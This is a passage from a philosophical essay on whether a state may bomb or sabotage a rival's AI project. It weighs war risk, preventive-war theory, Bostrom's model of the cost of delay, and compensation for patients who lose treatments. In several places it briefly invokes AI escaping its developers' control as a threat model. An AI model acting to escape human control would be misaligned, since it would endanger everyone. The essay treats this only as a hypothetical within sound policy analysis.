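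So the developer and the attacker each need a justification, and one side's lack of a justification does not give the other side one. If the developer has none, the project's leaders may have lost their right not to be stopped by certain means, but the nurse has done nothing to lose hers. An attacker who endangers her must still be able to justify that to her.

A government might reply that it answers to its own citizens. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Cibralic (2026) writes that leaders owe special protection to their own people, but that transformative AI also creates a duty to prevent grave harm to anyone, whatever their nationality. Cibralic argues that catastrophic and irreversible risks limit which strategies are permissible at all, and that leaders may favour their own citizens only within those limits, rather than simply balancing the two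 duties. A strike that made Americans somewhat safer by exposing third countries to nuclear war would be hard to justify within those limits. So would a reckless AI project, including one run by the government considering the strike.

### Who is responsible if the target retaliates

*Causation in the Law* (1959), by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, sets out an old legal rule that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the chain of causation between the first person's act and the harm. An attacker could use this rule to blame the whole war on the state that retaliated.

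One side's decision to fight does not always clear others of responsibility for the war. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, holds that the historical evidence against accidental wars is strong. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. If he is right, somebody always decides to fight. If that decision always cleared everyone who acted earlier, nobody could ever be responsible for provoking a war.

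An attacker who denies responsibility for a war because the rival chose to retaliate may also undermine the case for attacking. Nozick argues that an act which would be harmless without a further major decision to do wrong is not itself wrong, and that others may forbid it only if it is a planned step towards that wrong. By that reasoning, a rival that builds AGI but has not decided to dominate anyone with it has so far done nothing that others may stop. The attacker can't object to the project because of what the rival might later choose to do, yet ignore the rival's possible retaliation when judging the strike. An attacker who instead fears that the rival will lose control of its AI avoids this difficulty, because an AI that escapes its developers can do harm without any further decision from them.

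How much responsibility the attacker bears depends on whether the retaliation was foreseeable, whether it was lawful and whether it was excessive. Foreseeability depends on what the attacker knew or should have known, while lawfulness and excess depend on how the other state responds. The same retaliation can be foreseeable, begin as lawful defence and later become excessive, for example by destroying a city.

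Bombing another country's AI project could provoke retaliation that is both foreseeable and lawful. If a robber fires at a guard in a crowded bank, and the guard takes reasonable care in shooting back but kills a customer, most people would hold the robber chiefly responsible for the death. Some American states would convict him of murder. A bombed state's legal position is rather like the guard's. The United Nations Charter preserves a right of self-defence against armed attack, and Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. If the bombed state fires only at the bases that launched the attack, and a missile misses and kills a nurse, much of the responsibility for her death lies with the government that attacked first.

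McMahan and other philosophers deny that a person who is liable to attack has a right to defend himself against it. A murderer who shoots the policeman trying to stop him can't claim self-defence, even if the policeman drew first. If the AI project's leaders were liable in this way, their retaliation might be morally wrong even though it was legal, and they would bear more of the blame. But a government planning a strike should expect the target to respond as though it had a right to defend itself, because the target is unlikely to agree that it was liable.

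Responsibility is harder to assign when retaliation is excessive. If a state answers the loss of a data centre by destroying a city, it is directly responsible for those deaths. The attacker still bears some responsibility, because two parties can each be fully responsible for the same harm, as a hired killer and his client can be for a murder. The attacker is less culpable than the client because it didn't ask for the city to be destroyed, but if it foresaw the danger and attacked anyway, it risked those people's lives.

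Some philosophers would give less weight to harm that happens only because another party does wrong. Otherwise, they note, a government could protect any project, however monstrous, by threatening to respond with an atrocity. This argument has some merit, since we don't think the police must give every hostage-taker what he wants. But when police expect a hostage-taker to kill his prisoners, they take that into account in planning a raid. Discounting the harm may be reasonable when assigning blame, but it doesn't lower the risk of death for people who made no threat.

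Mueller's account of deterrence also suggests that a state attacking a rival's AI projects should foresee a harsh response. Such attacks would probably rely on hackers, agents or missiles and put few troops in danger, so the defender could not deter them by threatening heavy battlefield losses. Mueller thinks that threatening equal damage to the attacker's own AI industry would not be enough either. A defender that relied on punishment would have to threaten something worse, and the attacker should expect it to have planned for that.

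Covert sabotage can still lead to war. A state that doesn't know who attacked it cannot easily hit back, but it may hit back at the wrong country. If it blames the nurse's government, it acts in ignorance of what the saboteur has done, like the servant who carried the poisoned food. But the servant had no reason to suspect anything, whereas a government that retaliates on thin evidence is at fault for doing so. The saboteur is still answerable for creating the confusion, and more so if it planted evidence against someone else.

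### What makes a preventive attack likely

Political scientists have proposed that states sometimes start wars they might have avoided because they can't rely on a rival's promises. A state that is about to become much stronger may sincerely offer not to exploit its strength, but nobody can hold it to the offer once it is strong, so a declining rival may prefer to fight while it still can. In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether the race to AGI could produce this kind of pressure.

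Burdette and Demelash's framework has four variables: the character of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of the available preventive measures, the cost of those measures, and how far leaders believe that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who quotes the framework in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025), the two researchers find the danger greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Leaders feel still more pressure if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, rivals have time to catch up and less reason to attack.

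The fourth variable deserves more suspicion than the others when a government applies it to itself. A leader convinced that war is inevitable can conclude that a strike adds no risk of war. That conviction is often the least supported part of the case for attacking, and acting on it can cause the war the leader expected.

Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is relatively more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, a broader category because an attack need not lead to war. In both versions, the greater risk comes from the country that is ahead. This may be because a state that already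 had AGI would know what it stood to lose and might have better means of attack. It would also have a weaker claim to self-defense, since it would be using force to deny others something it had kept for itself.

Much therefore depends on what leaders believe. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford and another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI will not end the vulnerability of nuclear powers to one another. He doubts that it could enable a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence, partly because nobody could test either under real conditions and a defender could use decoys or other means of delivery. A nuclear state under threat could still answer with "nuclear risk or piecemeal nuclear use". If Fearon is right, a government that attacks a nuclear rival to avoid domination still risks nuclear retaliation, and does so to escape a danger it has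 exaggerated.

However, leaders might not believe him. Mueller thinks their expectations about AGI matter more to stability than how quickly it actually arrives. He adds that China's leaders might not want to attack American projects, because they could let the Americans do the expensive work, then steal the results and try to put them to better use.

Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty makes the race more dangerous. Sarah Kreps, whose chapter opens the volume's debate, sees the long, murky period before AGI as the main source of danger because states may misjudge one another's progress. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the danger. He shares AI Frontiers' worry about cut corners, and adds that a state that believes its deterrent is about to fail may feel it must strike first. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una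 carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty could make the pressure to attack especially powerful, or could discourage leaders from taking a great risk against a danger whose size and timing they do not know. Restraint seems the wiser response, particularly since *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* questions whether intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

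### What games and precedents can't show

A decision-maker considering an attack needs to know the chance of war if the attack happens, and none of this evidence provides it. When Burdette and Demelash call the probability of war low, they mean the chance that the race leads to war at all, which may be low partly because states are unlikely to attack. To use invented figures, if there were a 2 per cent chance of any state attacking and half of such attacks led to war, the overall chance of war by this route would be 1 per cent, but a president about to order an attack would face a 50 per cent chance. It would therefore be a bad mistake to quote the study as reassurance that a strike is safe.

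War games can reveal a misunderstanding or an escalation route that nobody had thought of, but they can't establish how often real governments would follow that route. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game RAND researchers built to study when competitors in the AI race would turn to cyberattacks or military force, how beliefs about the timing of AI progress affect players' tolerance for risk, and what stabilizes or destabilizes the competition. RAND rightly presents the early results as initial observations and hypotheses.

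One reason is that the players are not risking real cities. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warns that games give players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action, and that organisers struggle to control for players' backgrounds and states of mind. Even a well-funded programme could not run enough games to separate all these influences. If seven out of ten groups went to war in Breakwater, that would not mean the real probability of war was 70 per cent.

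Games are more useful for studying how people reason. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government after an AGI had been developed. Those who thought AGI gave a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. This fits Burdette and Demelash's account of what drives preventive attacks, but it does not show whether a president dealing with cautious generals and frightened allies would do the same.

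A mathematical model excludes the effect of players' moods but relies on assumptions about what each side wants. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games with stated payoffs and finds that adding cumulative risks to everyone, such as misuse or AI that escapes control, could create conditions for cooperation. This is useful for understanding incentives, but the probability of war in an actual crisis depends on whether leaders value the outcomes as the model assumes.

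There are very few real cases to learn from. Neither Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor nor its bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007 led to a major war, but neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, Iran fired missiles back. There is no close precedent for an open strike in peacetime on the research programme of a nuclear power. Even five comparable strikes without a major war would prove little. If each had carried a 45 per cent chance of war, all five would still have passed without war about once in twenty times.

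The cases are also a biased sample, because leaders tend to attack when they don't expect serious consequences. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme but did not go ahead, so nobody knows how China or the Soviet Union would have responded. The record of what happens after an attack therefore leaves out the attacks that looked most dangerous.

The case for a strike has to account for the chance of war, even if nobody can estimate it well. Supporters sometimes leave it out because it is uncertain and count only the AI risk that the strike would remove, which treats the chance of war as zero. The calculation should include how much the strike changes the chance of war, since the race itself might lead to war if nobody attacks. It should also include deaths at the site and the effect of a war on AI development elsewhere. Governments at war would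 have even more reason to race, which could cancel some of the strike's benefit even if the bombs hit their target.

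## The benefits of AI that other people lose

A strike on a data centre could lead to deaths far away even if it started no war. Suppose the destroyed project would have found a treatment for a fatal lung disease. A woman with the disease dies a year later, in a country that took no part in the dispute, and neither she nor her doctors ever learn that a treatment was close. The disease killed her, but she would have lived if the attacker had left the project alone.

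It matters in practice whether the attacker harmed her or only deprived her of a benefit, because people tend to think that someone is owed compensation only if she has been harmed. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* opens with this point.

### Stopping a rescue

Matthew Hanser (1999), in *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People From Being Saved*, argues that the distinction between killing and letting die leaves out a third category, preventing someone from being saved. Suppose a car is rolling towards a cliff with a helpless driver inside, and somebody moves a rock that would have stopped it. He didn't push the car, but he did more than stand by while the driver died. Hanser counts this as doing harm, because the driver would otherwise have received a benefit that saved his life.

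Hanser also disagrees with many philosophers about why killing is worse than letting die. They say it is worse because negative rights, the counterparts of Foot's negative duties, are stricter than positive ones. But moving the rock infringes a negative right, as killing does, and Hanser thinks that, other things being equal, it is no worse than letting the driver die. The strictness of negative rights therefore can't be what makes killing worse. He suggests instead that killing violates a right to continued life, while letting die and preventing a rescue both violate a right to life-saving aid.

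One of Hanser's examples makes this easier to believe. A man under fire in a crowd is morally permitted to duck, even though the bullet will then hit the person behind him, but he is not permitted to grab that person and use him as a shield. Hanser argues that ducking only prevents the bystander from being saved, since the man's body would have stopped the bullet, whereas using the bystander as a shield kills him.

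A strike on an AI project would kill the people working there and keep patients elsewhere from being saved. On Hanser's account, an attacker needs a stronger justification for killing ten engineers than for blocking a treatment that would have saved ten patients. The patients' deaths still matter, especially if there are ten thousand of them.

The obvious objection to Hanser's theory is that some people who stop a rescue seem as bad as killers, such as McMahan's enemy, who takes away the net below a falling man. Hanser accepts that preventing a rescue can be as objectionable as killing. In discussing a patient on life support, he says it matters greatly who disconnects the machine, for what reason and by what authority. This makes his theory a weaker guide to particular cases, because the judgment then depends largely on those further facts. In a strike, they mostly count against the attacker,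 who owns neither the chips nor the treatment and has no authority over the patients. It counts in the attacker's favour that, unlike McMahan's enemy, it doesn't want its victims dead.

Hanser also limits the category to people whose rescue was actually on its way. Destroying a finished medicine in a warehouse prevents identifiable people from being saved. If the target is instead a computer that might have helped to design a medicine ten years later, people lose a chance of rescue, and no patient could show that she would have lived.

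### Worse off than what?

Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, held that an act harms someone only if it leaves her interests in a worse condition than they would otherwise have been in. By this comparison, the strike leaves the woman with lung disease worse off. But she would have been just as badly off if the researchers had lost interest and stopped work, so the comparison measures her loss but doesn't show who is responsible for it. It can also miss a harm altogether, as it does in Sassan's case, because the second assassin would have killed the victim anyway.

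Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles, rejects the comparison. She holds that harms are conditions such as pain, disease, disability and death, which are bad for a person whatever the alternative would have been. She imagines a rich man who drops gold bars from a plane as gifts to the people of a prosperous island. One bar breaks an islander's arm. In her view, the rich man has harmed the islander and owes him something for the injury, even if the gold is worth far more to the islander than an unbroken arm.

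Shiffrin also distinguishes relieving a harm from conferring what she calls a pure benefit. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save his life, but a surgeon may not injure him to give him a superb memory. So a treatment for lung disease matters in a way that a more entertaining film does not, even if people would pay the same for both. Lost medicines should therefore weigh more heavily against a strike than lost luxuries. However, Shiffrin's view doesn't make the attacker the cause of the woman's disease, which began before the strike.

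Both accounts help with the AI case if we use Feinberg's comparison to measure the size of the loss and Shiffrin's distinction to help show how serious that kind of loss is.

### The same treatment, two years late

Suppose the lung disease kills 10,000 people a year and the treatment would have saved all of them. A two-year delay therefore costs 20,000 lives, whatever the cause. (The figures are invented.)

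If the delay happens because the developer stopped work, the patients usually have little ground for complaint. The developer had no general duty to invent medicines for them, just as a chemist who retires early does not wrong everyone she might have cured. Their complaint would be stronger if the developer had promised to develop the medicines or had accepted public money to do so. A developer that withdrew a treatment from patients already taking it would also owe them much more, because they had come to depend on it.

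If a supplier withheld its chips, the developer may have a complaint about a broken contract, but the patients were not parties to that contract. The patients have a stronger complaint if a government forbade a willing supplier to sell, because the government then stopped people who were trying to help them. The government needs a good reason for doing that, even though it took nothing that belonged to the patients or the developer.

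An attacker who destroyed the site stopped a rescue that used other people's resources. The patients can say that they asked the attacker only to leave the developer alone. They have a stronger complaint than patients whose developer gave up, even though the same number died. The researchers have a separate complaint, because the attacker also stopped them from helping.

A strike could still be justified if the project was dangerous enough to outweigh the patients' complaint. The complaint would remain, though, and could give them a claim to compensation.

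A government choosing between policies has to count the 20,000 deaths even when a delay violates nobody's rights. A common mistake in arguments about AI is to leave those deaths out because nobody had a right to the treatment. Another is to treat every lost benefit as a violated right, which would make a cautious laboratory as culpable as someone who bombs one.

### Estimating the cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people alive now.

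His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. After a successful launch of superintelligence, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching lengthens the average person's expected life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so *x* must be below about 97 per cent. If success brought only 60 years of life, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

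Bostrom then lets the decision-maker wait while researchers make the system safer. At a death rate of one in 40 a year, the average person has roughly a 5 per cent chance of dying during a two-year delay. If the initial risk of catastrophe were 20 per cent, researchers would have to reduce it to about 16 per cent in those two years for the delay to be worthwhile.

The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column discounts future years of life by 3 per cent a year, so later years count for less.

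| Initial risk of catastrophe | Yearly fall in that risk | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3 per cent discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | No fall | None | Never launch |
| 95% | 1% | 14.3 years | 92.9 years |

Most of the optimal delays in Bostrom's model are short, but if safety makes no progress, the result depends heavily on the discount rate. At a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately if there is no discounting, but never to launch if the rate is 3 per cent. A government that relied on either result would need to defend its choice of rate.

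In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once a capable system exists and researchers can test it, and he concludes that developers should often move quickly to that stage and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Old, sick or poor people would generally do better with an earlier launch, because they have less time to wait or less to lose.

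None of this means that a government should permit a rival's project, and Bostrom denies that his analysis supports any particular policy by itself. But in his model, waiting is worthwhile only because safety improves in the meantime, so a strike would have to lead to safety improvements as well as delay. It would not ensure any safety work, and it might kill or scatter some of the people who could do that work. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer abstains, giving up some of its own lead to take precautions. He warns that pauses imposed more widely could drive work underground or into military programmes, and that an international pause could lead to conflict if states accused one another of cheating.

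### Would the benefits have come?

Bostrom assumes the 1,400 years and does not estimate how likely they are. If a launch that killed nobody had only a 10 per cent chance of bringing lives of that length, and otherwise left people with their 40 years, the acceptable risk of catastrophe in his simplest model would still be about 77 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance, it would be about 25 per cent. These results follow from valuing each extra year equally, so that a small chance of an enormous lifespan outweighs a large chance of dying now.

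Most people don't value their lives in that way. Bostrom remarks that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. When he adds some risk aversion to his model, the best delays become somewhat longer. In his working paper, he calls it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but the model supports at most "plausible", the word he uses in the copy he posted on a forum.

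Even if the benefits are real, a strike might only postpone them, since another laboratory may find the lung treatment or the bombed one may rebuild. A two-year delay makes little difference to a healthy 25-year-old, but the 20,000 people who die in those two years lose everything the treatment could have given them. A temporary ban could also become permanent through repeated extensions, which Bostrom lists as one way a pause could go wrong.

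Postponement matters much less to someone who also cares about future generations. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even a very long delay can be best from that standpoint if it lowers the risk of extinction. One reader of the forum copy objected that his newer conclusion follows almost automatically from leaving future generations out, and that people alive today care what happens to humanity after them. Bostrom answered that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a more complex ethical view. The objection still limits how well the paper represents what existing people want, since their wishes extend beyond their lifespans.

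Supporters of a strike can also answer that an AI that escaped human control would cure nobody. If the project was certain to end that way, the woman with lung disease lost nothing when it was destroyed. But if the chance of that was 4 per cent, there was a 96 per cent chance that the system would not kill her, and part of that was a chance of treatment. The attacker should multiply the benefit of treatment by its probability instead of setting it to zero.

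A government that fears dominance can't use this reply, because it expects the rival to keep control of a very capable system, and such a system could produce new medicines. The rival might keep them for its own citizens or demand political concessions in exchange, but that is a separate argument and needs its own evidence. Even if it is correct, stopping the project would still deprive patients in the rival country of any new medicines.

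The loss also depends on what the attacker destroys. Bostrom accepts that less advanced or more specialised AI might bring medical breakthroughs, and says that a large fall in death rates would make it reasonable to wait longer for superintelligence. A measure that stopped only the largest training runs would let this medical research continue, but bombing a data centre that also served hospitals and drug companies would interrupt it and could hurt patients who already relied on those services.

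### Who would be owed compensation

Nozick's principle of compensation applies only when the forbidden activity is important in people's lives and nearly everyone does it, though some do it more dangerously than others. Part of his reason for requiring compensation is that the driver with epilepsy in his example might never have hurt anyone, and it seems unfair for him to bear the whole burden of other people not knowing whether he would.

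Nozick does not think that people must compensate a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or that a factory's neighbours must pay its owner for giving up a profitable but very risky process. He admits that whether they owe compensation depends on how one describes the activity, since using the risky process is also a way of earning a living, which nearly everyone does.

Training the most powerful AI models looks more like the factory's process than like driving. Only a few companies do it, so on a strict reading of the principle, an attacker would owe the developer nothing for stopping it. Describing the same work as running a business or doing medical research might give the developer a claim. The principle therefore gives the people of a bombed country a less certain claim than it first appears to.

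The patients' position is odder, because nobody has forbidden them to do anything. They are like a neighbour who lost her lifts to hospital when the driver with epilepsy was banned from driving. Nozick's principle, as he words it, does not cover her, but his reason for it applies to her at least as well as to the driver, since she also bears a loss for other people's safety and, unlike him, was never a danger to anyone. It would be strange to compensate a company for its lost business and offer nothing for the patients who died waiting for its product.

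On Nozick's account, those who gain the extra security should pay. If a strike really reduced the risk of human extinction, nearly everyone gained, including the patients, and the attacker could reasonably ask other states to share the cost. If it only kept a rival from becoming dominant, the attacker and its allies gained most and should pay most.

Whether a state could afford compensation depends on the size of the loss. At an invented rate of $1 million for each death, compensation for the 20,000 lung patients would come to $20 billion, which a rich state could pay. Counting all deaths over two years, at 170,000 a day, would bring the total to about 124 million deaths and the bill to about $124 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year. That is an upper limit, because no AI system would prevent every death from its first day, but even a small fraction of it would be more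 than any government could pay.

Compensation would also go to the wrong people, because the dead cannot receive it and nobody could list those whom an undiscovered treatment would have saved. Nozick considers a scheme that pays the estates of people killed by risky activities and lets people sell the right to that payment while they are alive. But such a scheme needs a known risk and a payer who will honour the debt.

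Compensation in kind seems more workable. Just as the driver gets taxi rides instead of a car, patients could get another route to treatment. The attacker could fund research on the same diseases, share its own medical discoveries with the bombed country, and supply computing power for medical projects that pose no comparable danger. That would help patients who were still alive and cost much less than paying for every death. But the two countries would have to be talking to each other, and they probably would not be after a strike that led to war.

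## Just cause: whether a rival's AI project justifies force

A government needs a just cause to attack, even if it compensates everyone its strike harms. Nearly everyone except pacifists accepts defence against an armed attack as a just cause, but a company that trains a model in its own country has attacked nobody. The case for a strike therefore depends on what the project might lead to, and people have argued for centuries about whether a future danger is ever enough to justify force.

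### How long a state must wait

In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States, where they seized and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that had been supplying rebels in Canada. When Britain pleaded self-defence, Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that this required an instant and overwhelming necessity that left no choice of means and no time to deliberate. Lawyers still use his test for pre-emptive force. *Preemption* (Cook, 2010), a review of a book of essays on the subject, says lawyers have kept the exception very narrow because they fear that others would interpret a wider one permissively.

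A training run expected to yield superintelligence in a year fails Webster's test because other governments have time to deliberate. A run due to finish tonight would probably fail too, since finishing a model is not an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect powerful nations to view a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an "imminent threat to their continued existence". Such a rival might be able to attack at any moment, but it may not have decided to.

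The political theorist Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that Webster's standard makes states wait too long. He would let a state strike first once it faces a sufficient threat, meaning that another state clearly intends to injure it, active preparations make that intent a real danger, and waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, greatly increases the risk.

Walzer's main example is Israel's first strike in June 1967. In the three weeks before it, Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Egypt could keep its regular army on the border indefinitely, while Israel relied on reservists who couldn't stay in uniform for long. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start the war, but he considers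 the Israeli strike clearly legitimate.

### A training run with a year to go

Walzer does not count boastful speeches as evidence of intent to injure, so a minister's promise that his country will "win the AI century" would not qualify. A training run is weak evidence too, because a government could want the same model for medicine, business or defence. By contrast, Walzer argues that Nasser's troop movements served no goal more limited than putting Israel in danger. If the fear is that a rival will lose control of its AI, that danger involves no intent to injure.

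Walzer also denies that the military build-up of an ordinary arms race amounts to a threat, unless it breaks a limit the parties have formally or tacitly agreed to. If stockpiling missiles doesn't qualify, training a model that might one day help to design them hardly could. Under a treaty that capped the size of training runs, a secret run by a state that had signed would be much more threatening, but the treaty would not turn a run by a state that had refused to sign into a threat. This is a weakness in Yudkowsky's proposal, which would enforce the cap against both.

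Of Walzer's three conditions, the argument for a strike is strongest on the risk of waiting. If the finished system could defeat any defence, a state that waited a year might be unable to protect itself afterwards. But this argument depends on a forecast about a project outsiders can barely observe. The condition also requires that anything short of fighting would greatly increase the risk, and a year leaves far more time to negotiate than Israel had in 1967. Even if the training run meets this condition, it fails the other two unless the attacker has separate evidence of hostile plans.

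### Why a general permission is dangerous

Some governments would like to act against any sufficiently grave future danger, even without a present threat. The United States claimed something close to this in its 2002 National Security Strategy, and invaded Iraq the following year. In *Preventive War*, first published in English in 2004, Luban (2016) argues that a general permission of this kind would make wars too frequent and too routine. He thinks the ban on striking first is justified because it prevents wars, not because it protects sovereignty. The ban need not bind the Security Council, since the United Nations Charter reserves preventive force to the Council, as Kaufman (2005) points out in *What's Wrong With Preventive War?*

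Luban takes part of his argument from Thomas Schelling, a theorist of nuclear strategy. Shue (2005) sets out the reasoning step by step in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*. If two rivals each expect the other not to strike first, both can wait, and each one's waiting makes it safer for the other to wait. If both believe that a state is permitted to strike based on its own risk calculations, neither can predict what the other will calculate. One may then have to strike first in self-defence to stop the other from doing the same.

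Suppose Washington announced that it would bomb any foreign project that came close to superintelligence. Beijing could no longer assume that waiting was safe. It would have reason to hide its data centres, and perhaps to attack American bombers or data centres first. Washington would then have better grounds to fear China than before. The announcement could reassure a rival only if giving up its project made the rival safe, and China would not be safe if the American project carried on. This weakens the hope that the announcement would prevent wars by deterring dangerous projects.

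Shue accepts that the argument gives no reason to spare terrorists who would kill as many people as they could whatever anyone else did, since their behaviour doesn't respond to ours. A superintelligence beyond human control might resemble them. But a strike would hit the governments and companies that might build one, and they do respond to what others do.

Luban allows an exception for serious threats from rogue states, which he defines as states with a militaristic outlook, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it and a growing capacity to do harm. A rival's progress in AI could satisfy only the last of these criteria, and the attacker would have to establish the others from the rival's conduct. Luban also rules out preventive war to protect an economic interest in rising living standards, so a government could not use his exception to keep its AI industry ahead. Shue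 describes him as largely defending the Bush administration's policy, which makes Luban sound more permissive than he is.

Rodin makes a different criticism in *War and Self-Defense*, arguing that the simple analogy between a person defending herself and a state defending itself needs rethinking. Someone who kills in self-defence usually kills her attacker to save a life, whereas a state at war kills many people who made none of the decisions, and may do so to protect its independence when no lives are at stake. Rodin considers a bloodless invasion, in which the invaders would kill only if the defenders resisted. Domination through AI might take that form, with a country losing control of its own affairs without anyone being killed. A person's right to kill to stay alive does not obviously give a country the right to kill thousands of people to prevent that loss of control.

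### People who have not yet done wrong

A rule against preventive war could have good effects and still forbid a particular strike that would have wronged nobody. Whether any such strikes exist depends on who would die in them. McMahan finds preventive force easier to justify in principle than most theorists do, but almost as hard to justify in practice as they do.

McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, points out that all defence is preventive, because nobody can defend against harm already suffered. An attack in progress is good evidence of further harm, but even then the attacker may repent or fall ill before doing more. In McMahan's Paralysis Case, you have an illness that will leave you temporarily paralysed in about a week. An enemy has told you that he will kill you then, and you have found the detailed plan in his diary. The police don't believe you, and you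 can't leave the only hospital able to keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill him now if nothing else will stop him.

He contrasts this with the Future Killer Case, in which a five-year-old boy has a rare combination of genes. More than 99 per cent of people with it become serial killers, whatever treatment they receive. Perhaps it would be permissible for society to keep the boy away from other people for life. But this would wrong him, because he has done nothing to lose his rights, and society would owe him as happy a life as it could arrange. The prediction about the boy may be more reliable than the one about the enemy, but the enemy's case is morally different because he has made himself responsible for the danger.

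McMahan describes several ways of becoming responsible in this sense. One is to commit an offence that could itself help to justify war and that also makes a later attack more likely. For example, if Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction in 2003, it would have been breaking the 1991 ceasefire. But no treaty forbids states to train powerful models, so a rival that does so has committed no comparable offence. Planning an attack can also make someone liable, as in the Paralysis Case. A schedule for training a model would not be evidence of such planning, unlike minutes of a meeting in which a rival's generals set a date for disabling another country's nuclear arsenal.

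*The conditions of liability to preventive attack* goes further than the law. In it, McMahan accepts that a firm intention to kill can be enough to make someone liable, even before any preparation. He extends this to a man who is still undecided. If the man seriously considers a murder, and so raises his victim's risk of death from almost nothing to 10 per cent, McMahan thinks he should bear the burden of removing that risk. By this standard, leaders who debated whether to subjugate their neighbours with superintelligence could already be liable. But it is hard to find out what a government intends, because it contains many people with conflicting aims. McMahan suggests that anyone confident of predicting a government's behaviour should check last year's newspapers to see how often such predictions came true.

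McMahan thinks there is a very strong case that Israel's attack on Osirak was legitimate. Iraq had refused to sign the armistice agreements of 1949, and an official newspaper in Baghdad had stated that the reactor was for use against "the Zionist enemy". Once the reactor was running, bombing it would have released radioactive material. He adds that the raid caused no casualties, though other accounts say it killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. An AI project could present a similar deadline, because a finished model is easy to copy and hard to destroy. But a deadline only explains why an attacker would rather act early, and isn't evidence that the rival means harm.

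Preventive war also usually kills the wrong people. It seldom targets the leaders who plan an aggression, and the soldiers it kills may know nothing about the plan. McMahan argues that such soldiers can still be liable if they chose to join, if they would obey an order to fight, and if their government is going to order them into an unjust war. A strike on a data centre would kill engineers, who also chose their work. But their contribution would end once the model was finished, so they might never have to obey an order to attack anyone. That makes them more like workers in an arms factory, and many of them would have contributed very little. In *Complicitous Liability in War*, Bazargan (2013) raises the same difficulty about soldiers who individually contribute very little, and appeals to their complicity in the joint effort to explain their liability. That explanation might extend to a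 senior researcher who shared the project's aims, but extending it to a night cleaner would be far-fetched.

Philosophers call McMahan a revisionist because he rejects the traditional view that soldiers on both sides are equally permitted to kill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most revisionists would still leave the law of war largely unchanged, mainly for pragmatic reasons. So someone could accept his argument for a particular strike and still want preventive war to remain illegal.

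### Developers who mean no harm

The man with the diary intends to kill, but an AI developer may only want to build a successful product. Luban excludes threats whose gravity doesn't come from the target's intentional actions, because counting them would justify too many wars. His exclusion could be read either way here, since developers would build a superintelligence intentionally but lose control of it unintentionally. Still, a disaster that the builders are trying to avoid seems close to what he wants to exclude.

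In philosophy, an "innocent threat" is someone who endangers others through no fault of their own. In an example from Nozick, you are at the bottom of a well when someone throws a man down it, and he will crush you unless you destroy him with a ray gun. Many people think you may fire, although the man did not choose to fall and it is hard to see how he could have lost his right not to be killed.

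Developers did make a choice, so McMahan's Conscientious Driver is a closer comparison. She keeps her car in good order and drives carefully to the cinema, but a freak event sends the car towards a pedestrian, who can save himself only by killing her. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill her, because one of them has to die and she, though not to blame, chose to do something she knew carried a small risk to others. Not everyone agrees, but if McMahan is right, careful developers whose system had broken loose could be liable to defensive force without having done anything blameworthy.

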